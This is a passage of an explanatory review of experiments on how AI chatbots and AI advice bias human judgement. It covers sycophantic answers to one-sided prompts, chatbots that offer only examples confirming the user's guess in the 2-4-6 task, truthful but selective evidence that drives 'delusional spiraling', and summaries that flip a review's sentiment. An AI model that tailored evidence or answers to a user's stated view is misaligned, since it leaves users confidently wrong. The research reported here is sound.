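### How the question shapes the answer

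With newer models, a request for one-sided evidence seems to matter more than a stated belief. In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) gave six models 160 prompts on ten topics. Each prompt stated a belief and ended with a yes-or-no question. Some also asked the model to focus on evidence for the belief, and others on evidence against it.

If these requests had no effect, the answers would go in the requested direction half the time. They did so 59 percent of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 84 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, with the other models in between. When the prompt stated a belief but made no request, only 47 to 57 percent of answers agreed with the user. Setting the models to reason for longer made no clear difference.

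A model that lists only supporting evidence on request is following an instruction, like the lawyer in Nickerson's example. But the final question was about what was true, and 75 percent of answers still went in the direction requested earlier, even when the question was whether a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees.

The weak effect of a stated belief in Adas and colleagues' study may not extend to harder questions. The study's factual questions were very easy, such as whether gravity makes objects fall, so the user's belief was unlikely to change the models' answers. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested 14 models on 42,000 factual questions and found that user opinions influenced every model.

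### Chatting instead of typing keywords

The search tool can also affect what people ask. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, had 115 Americans research a disputed policy, such as student debt relief, and write a short essay. Some used a keyword search engine. Others used a chatbot built on GPT-4, either with or without links to its sources. For each topic, all three tools drew on the same balanced set of documents. The team scored each person's queries as follows:

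confirmatory querying = % of queries favouring the person's view − % of queries against it

The average share of one-sided queries was 1.5 percent with the search engine, 15.0 percent with the plain chatbot and 16.2 percent with the chatbot that gave links. People made three or four queries each, so the difference between the search engine and either chatbot amounts to roughly one extra one-sided query for every two people.

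Part of the difference may arise because people can express an opinion more easily in a full sentence than in a few keywords. Chat may therefore have revealed a leaning that people already had. When the chatbot was neutral, its users' attitudes and essays were no more one-sided than those of search engine users, despite the extra one-sided queries. But when they read two new articles afterwards, chatbot users showed a stronger preference for the one on their own side.

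In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues gave 148 new participants chatbots that were neutral or biased towards or against their views. Confirmatory querying averaged 42.9 percent with an agreeing chatbot, compared with 15.6 percent with a neutral one, so one-sided answers can lead to more one-sided questions. The figure was 12.3 percent with an opposing chatbot, which didn't have the reverse effect.

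A later experiment with newer models also found that chat narrowed people's searches, though it concerned tastes instead of opinions. Allu and Kagan (2026), in *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, asked people in New York and New Jersey to choose from several thousand live events, with a chance of winning tickets to their choice. Each person had ordinary filters, a chatbot, or both. People with both valued their chosen event about 22 percent more than people with only the chatbot, who also spent 26 percent more time searching.

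Without a menu, chatbot users asked for the kinds of events they assumed were available, so they often searched too narrowly or for things that weren't in the catalogue. The chatbot did no better with GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4 than with the older GPT-4.1 mini. These results support the idea that the interface affects how people search, but they don't replicate Sharma and colleagues' finding about opinionated questions.

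### Why a perfect reasoner can be misled

In these experiments, people's own questions were often one-sided. But Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, argue that a chatbot can mislead even an unbiased user who follows Bayes' rule perfectly, as long as it picks examples to fit the user's hypothesis and the user doesn't realise this.

Suppose a user has seen the numbers 2, 4, 6 and is considering two rules. The narrow rule is "even numbers going up by 2", and the broad rule, which is the true one, is "any three even numbers". The user thinks the narrow rule is 80 percent likely. Every example of the narrow rule goes up by 2, and we assume that 20 percent of examples of the broad rule do too.

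The user suggests the narrow rule, and the chatbot offers 8, 10, 12. The user assumes that this is a random example of the hidden rule, which makes the likelihood ratio 1/0.2, or 5. The odds on the narrow rule rise from 4:1 to 20:1, so the user is 95 percent sure of it. Another such example raises the odds to 100:1, or 99 percent. The user calculates correctly both times, but the chatbot would have chosen an example that goes up by 2 whether or not the narrow rule was true, so the examples gave no information about the rule.

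Batista and Griffiths also show the average result across many users. They assume that users name each rule with a probability equal to their belief in it, so 80 out of 100 users with these beliefs would name the narrow rule and 20 the broad one. The chatbot then gives each user a random example of the rule they named.

| Rule the user names | Chatbot's example | Users | Belief in the narrow rule afterwards |
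|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Goes up by 2 | 80 | 95% |
| Broad | Goes up by 2 | 4 | 95% |
| Broad | Doesn't go up by 2 | 16 | 0% |

The average belief in the narrow rule is still 80 percent, because 84 percent of users are now 95 percent sure of it and the rest have ruled it out. In general:

average of p(rule | old evidence, new example) = p(rule | old evidence)

This holds because the chatbot draws its examples from the users' expectations. Across all users, each kind of example appears exactly as often as they expected, so the group learns nothing. But most individuals become more certain, and in this case most of them are wrong. If everyone named the rule they thought more likely, all 100 users would end up 95 percent sure of the false rule, a worse result.

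A chatbot that ignored the user's guess and picked even numbers at random would do much better. After one example, 80 of the 100 users would have ruled out the narrow rule, and the average belief in it would be 19 percent. After two examples, the average would be about 4 percent.

### The 2-4-6 task with a chatbot

Batista and Griffiths tested this prediction on 557 people, using a version of Wason's task in which the hidden rule was "all three numbers must be even". The chatbot, GPT-5.1, chose the triples for the players, so the players' testing strategy couldn't explain the results. In each of three rounds, players saw a triple, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. Everyone started with 2, 4, 6.

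The researchers randomly assigned people to different versions of the chatbot. One gave triples that fitted both the person's guess and the true rule. Another gave triples that fitted the true rule but contradicted the guess. A third used a prepared list of random even numbers. The default version had no special instructions on how to choose triples.

| Chatbot's triples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
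|---|---|---|
| Random | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who used the default chatbot became more confident, although hardly any of them found the rule. Most people who saw random triples didn't find it either, but their confidence fell sharply, as it should when a guess turns out to be wrong.

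The results for confidence are stronger than those for discovery. Batista and Griffiths had predicted that fewer people would find the rule with confirming triples than with disconfirming ones, but the difference of 5.7 percentage points wasn't significant (p = .143). The default chatbot did worse than the disconfirming one, but the difference was barely significant (p = .043, one-sided). The largest gap, between the default chatbot and random triples, was highly significant, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

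Dropout was also higher with random triples, where 16.1 percent of people left before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 percent with confirming triples. If the people who struggled most were the most likely to leave, the 29.5 percent discovery rate with random triples is too high. But dropout probably can't explain the whole gap. If 16.1 percent of the random group were missing from the discovery figures and none of them would have found the rule, the rate would still be about 25 percent.

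It is less certain that the default chatbot was sycophantic. After seeing 2, 4, 6, many people guess "even numbers going up by 2". The most obvious next example is 8, 10, 12, which fits that guess. A chatbot that ignored people's guesses and gave obvious examples could therefore have produced similar results. To check, researchers could replace each person's guess with a randomly chosen false one and see whether the chatbot's triples changed to fit it.

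A fifth version of the chatbot praised people's thinking but had no instructions about triples. With this version, 11.8 percent of people found the rule, slightly more than with the default, which also suggests that the choice of examples matters more than flattery. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) separated content from tone in a preregistered experiment on attitudes to ranked-choice voting. One-sided information had a strong effect on people's attitudes, and a sycophantic tone had a smaller effect of its own.

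Batista and Griffiths' argument implies that a user can come to see a false belief as confirmed without either the user or the model reasoning with a human-style bias. The user weighs the evidence correctly but is mistaken about how the chatbot chose it. The chatbot only has to offer examples that suit the conversation, which it can do without holding a belief or misjudging evidence. A paired-prompt test of the model's own judgement could therefore easily miss the effect. The participants may well have had biases, but according to the argument, the effect doesn't require them.

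### A chatbot that tells only the truth

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) used simulations to test whether the loop breaks if the chatbot can state only facts, or if the user knows that it might be sycophantic. In each of 100 rounds, a simulated user states an opinion on a yes-or-no question. The chatbot has two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 percent chance of pointing to the truth, and tells the user about one of them.

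An impartial chatbot picks one at random, so it supports the false answer 40 percent of the time. A sycophantic but truthful one picks whichever fits the user's opinion. If the user leans towards the false answer, it can support that answer whenever at least one piece of evidence does:

1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64

The user therefore hears true evidence for the false answer 64 percent of the time, mistakes it for a random sample, and becomes more confident in that answer.

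Chandra and colleagues counted how often users became at least 99 percent sure of the false answer. Restricting the chatbot to true statements made this rarer, but it still happened significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot, even when only a tenth of the responses were sycophantic. It was also rarer, though still possible, among users who knew about sycophancy and tried to estimate how common it was. A sycophantic chatbot that stuck to the truth misled these users more often than one that made things up, probably because selective use of facts is harder to detect.

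These simulations show what can happen but don't measure how often it does. Real users can consult other sources, whereas the simulated user gets information only from the chatbot. Real users may also be worse than an ideal reasoner at noticing sycophancy.

### Correcting the question or the answer

Leung and Urminsky had limited success in getting users to correct for narrow searches themselves. Asking people to search a second time didn't weaken the link between their earlier and final beliefs, though this study had only 130 participants. People who don't realise that their first query was one-sided have little reason to make the next one broader.

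In a larger study, some people had to consider, before searching, how their beliefs might differ if they used the opposite search term. This simple prompt roughly halved the gap in beliefs between people who searched for caffeine's benefits and people who searched for its risks, from 1.67 to 0.87 points. But imagining the opposite results can't give people the information those results contain.

Changing the answers worked better. In one study, 793 people asked a chatbot their own questions about how age affects mental abilities. Half got ChatGPT's most relevant answer and half got a balanced answer with pros and cons, both limited to about 250 words. The balanced answers left people more positive about ageing, with an average rating of 3.98 compared with 3.40. People rated both kinds of answer about equally useful and relevant. A search engine that alternated results for the user's own term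 with results for "caffeine health risks and benefits" also changed people's beliefs, and they didn't find it less useful.

These studies measured whether beliefs changed, not whether they became more accurate. A balanced answer could make beliefs less accurate by giving a weak case as much space as a strong one. Leung and Urminsky acknowledge that broader results could expose some users to more misinformation and don't help someone who only wants the Eiffel Tower's opening hours.

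A search tool can also broaden a question before searching. Leung and Urminsky found that the AI version of Bing turned "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons". But it didn't do this consistently, and the narrow search effect still appeared when people used it to look up caffeine. Another option is a "Search Broadly" button, which 84 percent of people in a small survey said they would be interested in, though many might rarely click it. Allu and Kagan's results support keeping menus and filters next to the chat box, where users can see options they wouldn't have thought to ask for.

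Broadening a single question may not be enough if the chatbot remembers the user's views from earlier conversations, because even a neutral question could then get an answer that fits those views. Researchers at University College London have registered a trial, *AI-Induced Confirmation Bias*, to study how this kind of memory affects beliefs. Participants will discuss their political views with an AI interviewer, then forecast future events with help from an AI system. The trial is due to end in September 2027.

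## Experiments on people who decide with AI advice

Some AI systems give a verdict, such as that a scan shows a tumour or that an invoice looks fraudulent, and a person decides whether to accept it. If the verdict is wrong, the person may accept it without checking, which is called automation bias. They may look at the evidence but stay anchored on the AI's answer. They may also learn the AI's mistake and keep making it when they no longer have the AI's advice.

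### Anchoring and automation bias

It isn't an error to give some weight to good advice. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, describe the right amount with Bayes' rule and add exponents to represent biases:

odds on "yes" = (evidence ratio)ᵃ × (AI ratio)ᵇ × (earlier odds)ᶜ

The two ratios are likelihood ratios, one for the evidence and one for the AI's answer. For an ideal reasoner, a, b and c all equal 1. If someone anchors on the AI, b is above 1, and if they have confirmation bias, c is above 1.

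Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely at first, and the AI is right 80 percent of the time, so its "yes" has a ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4. The evidence favours "no" by 6 to 1. The odds on "yes" should be 4/6, so the right answer is "no". For an anchored person with a b of 2, the odds are 16/6, so they wrongly say "yes". A person who never looks at the evidence has an a of 0 and odds of 4, and makes the same mistake.

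One wrong answer therefore isn't enough to tell which bias caused it, but giving people stronger evidence could separate the two. If the evidence favoured "no" by 100 to 1, the anchored person would switch to "no", while the person who never looked at the evidence would still say "yes". Few experiments vary the evidence this way, so most measure a mixture of anchoring and automation bias.

In an experiment on Amazon's crowdwork site Mechanical Turk, Rastogi and colleagues found that people anchored less on an AI's answer when they had more time for each decision. This fits the theory that people stop adjusting away from an anchor early to save effort. In a second experiment, the researchers allocated limited time according to the AI's confidence. When people could also see that confidence, this helped them reject wrong answers that the AI gave with low confidence, but they performed about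 as well overall as under other ways of dividing the time.

### A simulated diagnosis task

To find out whether people keep making an AI's errors without its help, researchers have to remove the AI. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, did this with an invented disease, Lindsay Syndrome. Participants saw images of tissue made of 2,500 dark and light cells. In one version of the task, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light. Participants had to pass a practice round before they started.

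Some participants saw each image with a label, "positive" or "negative", that supposedly came from an AI but was written by the researchers. In the first two experiments, the labels were right for 50 of the 60 samples. They were wrong for the ten samples that were 40 percent dark, which were negative but labeled "positive".

In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, people with the labels misclassified an average of 2.2 of these ten samples, and people without them misclassified 0.7. The next two experiments had about 200 participants each, recruited through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. These experiments added a phase in which people who had used the AI worked without it. The table shows how often people misclassified the samples that were 40 percent dark.

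| Experiment | Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | AI, then no AI | 35% | 18% |
| | No AI in either phase | 6% | 5% |
| Third | AI, then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| | No AI, then AI | 7% | 37% |

People made almost no errors on the other samples, so the task was easy. Deferring to this AI was also a mistake. People working alone were right about these samples 94 percent of the time, which gives their judgment a likelihood ratio of about 16. An AI that is right 50 times out of 60 has a ratio of 5. If the two err independently, the person is about three times as likely as the AI to be right when they disagree.

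In the third experiment, 81 percent of people said they had noticed the AI making mistakes, but noticing wasn't enough to protect them. Doing the task alone first didn't help either. That group's error rate rose from 7 to 37 percent when the labels appeared. Error rates probably varied widely between people, however. In the third experiment's unaided phase, the standard deviation of the error rate was larger than the average, which suggests that some people made most of the errors and many made few or none.

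Vicente and Matute offer two explanations for the errors that remained. People who had relied on the labels may have been slow to start examining the images properly again, or they may have learned a new rule from the AI. The second explanation fits better. All the labels, including the wrong ones, followed a simple rule, that a sample is positive if at least 40 percent of its cells are dark. Someone who had learned this rule would also call a half-dark, half-light sample positive. The unaided phase included five such samples, which neither the instructions nor the AI had covered. People who had used the AI called more of them positive than people who had not, an average of 2.9 compared with 2.2 in the second experiment and 3.7 compared with 2.7 in the third.

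The study shows that an error can persist after the AI's advice stops, but it doesn't show for how long. Vicente and Matute describe the influence as long-term, although participants began the unaided phase right after the assisted one. Participants had also learned the correct rule only minutes earlier, so they had little experience to weigh against the AI's labels.

### From people to an algorithm and back

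An AI's error may come from people. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) followed a small bias from one group of people to an algorithm and then to a new group of people.

The first 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sadder and half happier, so an unbiased person would answer "more sad" about half the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on the group's 5,000 answers. A new group of 50 people did the task alone, then judged 300 more sets with the network. For each of these, they answered, saw the network's answer and could change their own.

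In a parallel chain, people replaced the network. They saw the first group's answers and then judged new faces, and another new group saw their judgements. The table shows how often people or the network answered "more sad" at each step.

| Step | Chain with an AI | Chain of people |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| Network or people who learned from the first group | 65.3% | 54.8% |
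| New group, working alone | 49.9% | 50.6% |
| New group, seeing the others' answers | 56.3% | 51.5% |

In the chain with the AI, the new group's rate rose from 50.7 percent in the first block of sets to 61.4 percent in the last. These figures count only the answers people gave before they saw the network's answer to the same set, so people had learned to see the faces as sadder and weren't just copying. The rate did not rise significantly in the chain of people.

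Glickman and Sharot describe this as amplifying an initial human bias, which is true of the whole chain but less true of the people at the end. The new group started with a slight bias towards "more sad", but it disappeared with practice before they encountered the network, which seems to have brought it back.

The network amplified the bias because the human answers were noisy. If the training answers are random and 53 percent of them are "more sad", the faces don't help predict an answer. The best policy is then to always answer "more sad", which matches 53 percent of the answers but turns a 3-point bias into a 50-point one. The network did this when the researchers trained it on random answers. When they trained it on correct answers with a 3-point bias added, its bias stayed at 3 points. The real human answers were right 63 percent of the time, and training on them produced a bias between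 these two.

This kind of amplification comes from always giving the most likely answer. A system that gave each answer as often as people did would have kept the bias at 3 points. So whether a language model amplifies a human bias this way may depend partly on how it picks its answers. This experiment can't show whether it does, because it used a small image classifier.

People in the new group might have followed the network because its answers were more biased than a person's, or because they trusted an AI more. To separate these explanations, the researchers swapped the labels in two more groups of 50. The last column shows how much the share of "more sad" answers rose from each group's starting level.

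| Source of the answers | What people were told | Changed their answer after a disagreement | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 |
| AI | Person | 16.8% | 3.9 |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 2.5 |
| People | Person | 11.3% | 0.9 (not significant) |

Calling the source an AI affected whether people changed an answer on the spot far more than the answers themselves did, but both affected what people learned over time. Accepting advice and absorbing its bias are therefore at least partly separate, and a warning that makes people less willing to accept advice might not stop them from learning its errors.

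A second task tested whether the same learning can improve people's judgments. On each trial, 120 people estimated what percentage of a cloud of dots was moving to the right, then saw a program's estimate. They worked with three simple programs: one accurate, one that overestimated by about 25 points, and one that was wrong in random directions. With the biased program, people's average error towards the right grew from 0.6 to 2.7 points, so they absorbed only a small part of its bias. With the accurate program, the typical size of their errors fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. People said that the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, but the measured influence was the same. The increase in bias and the gain in accuracy both appeared again in follow-up groups of 50, who used a single program for longer.

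### Checking an AI's figures

Many workplaces have people review AI output as a safeguard. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this with 2,784 people in the United States, also recruited through Prolific. Each person checked ten greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. The figures supposedly came from an AI, but the researchers had prepared them by hand. The first three were either all correct or all incorrect. Only the other seven, four of which were incorrect, counted towards the results.

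Half of the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to enter the correct value. People who had to enter a value marked fewer figures as wrong, so they missed more of the AI's errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68 percent, compared with 66 percent for the other group, but the difference disappeared in an analysis that adjusted for other factors.

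Beck and colleagues interpret this as people avoiding extra work. That would explain the missed errors, but the drop in false alarms could have another cause. Someone who has to find the right value may look at the table again and discover that the AI was correct. So the extra work may have made some people check less and others check more.

A week before the experiment, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey on their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more favourable views missed more errors and were less accurate. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures.

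It doesn't follow that sceptics make better reviewers in general, because the AI in this study was wrong so often. If e is the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, then:

accuracy = e × share of errors caught + (1 − e) × share of correct answers accepted

Suppose a sceptic catches 80 percent of an AI's errors and accepts 70 percent of its correct answers, while a more trusting person catches 65 percent and accepts 80 percent. When four out of seven answers are wrong, the sceptic judges 76 percent of them correctly and the trusting person 71 percent. When only one in 20 is wrong, the sceptic judges 70.5 percent correctly and the trusting person 79 percent. Accuracy alone isn't always the right measure, because missing an error may do far more harm than a false alarm, for example when the AI has overlooked a tumour.

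Offering a bonus of £0.75 to the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect. The bonus was small and most participants had no chance of winning it, so this result is weak evidence about incentives in general. Whether the first three figures were right or wrong also made no clear difference, so a good or bad first impression of the AI didn't seem to last.

Lack of knowledge may explain many of the missed errors better than trust in AI does. People caught 82 percent of misspelled or invented numbers and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of errors that they couldn't recognise without understanding the reporting rules. The study had no group that read the tables without AI suggestions, so it can't show how many of the mistakes the suggestions caused.

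### Summaries that change the tone of a review

Sometimes people see an AI's summary of the evidence rather than its recommendation. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models' summaries changed the sentiment of the original text in 26.42 percent of cases. It also reports that people were 32 percent more likely to buy a product after reading a summary of a review than after reading the review itself.

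According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, the 70 participants said they would buy the product in 84 percent of cases after reading summaries and in 52 percent after reading the original reviews. The 32 percent is the difference in percentage points. Participants were about 60 percent more likely to say they would buy after reading summaries.

But Alessa and colleagues used only summaries that had wrongly turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one, as they explain in a reply to the paper's reviewers. In an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, only about 4 percent of review summaries from four models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Phi-3-mini and two small Llama 3 models) made this kind of change. If each such summary raised purchases by 32 points, the average effect over all summaries would be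 about 1.3 points. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which would presumably lower purchases.

The 26.42 percent figure covers news interviews as well as product reviews. For reviews alone, the average over the six models tested is about 22 percent. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and most are small. Some of the measured effect may also be measurement error. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each text as positive, neutral or negative, and its labels matched the reviewers' star ratings 92 percent of the time. If it mislabelled 8 percent of texts at random, its labels for a review and a perfectly faithful summary could differ in up to 15 percent of cases. The error rate is probably lower than that, because its errors on a review and its summary are probably related, but the Llama models' rates for reviews were only about 15 percent.

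The experiment on buyers also lacked a group that read accurate summaries, so some of the 32-point gap could come from reading a short, tidy text instead of a long, rambling one. The statistical test seems to have counted each choice separately instead of grouping each person's choices, which would make the result less certain than its tiny p-value suggests. The gap is still large, and a response to the summary's tone is quite plausible.

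Whether the buyers were biased is less clear. A summary that leaves out a reviewer's complaints changes which facts the buyer sees as well as the wording, so this isn't a pure framing effect. Someone who has read only the summary has good reason to be more interested in the product. The buyers may have been misinformed without making any error of judgement, much like the ideal reasoner who receives selected examples from a chatbot.

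### From online volunteers to professionals

Most participants in these studies were paid online volunteers who had just learned the task, and the "AI" was often a set of labels or figures that researchers had written. This made the experiments well controlled, since the researchers knew exactly which advice was wrong, but it also makes the effect sizes a poor guide to what happens in a hospital or a bank.

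Vicente and Matute describe an experiment by Adam and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations strongly influenced both experts and non-experts deciding how to respond to a mental health emergency. In another study they cite, wrong AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate at choosing antidepressants. Participants in both studies could see the advice when they decided, so the results are evidence of anchoring or automation bias, but they don't show that people keep making the errors afterwards.

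Professional work could make lasting errors more or less likely. A radiologist has years of training that could help spot an AI's mistakes, and sometimes finds out what a patient had. But a radiologist might use the same system for thousands of cases, and Glickman and Sharot found that bias grew with exposure over just 300. They note that nobody had measured how long the effect lasts. Researchers could start by testing the same people again a week later, without the AI.
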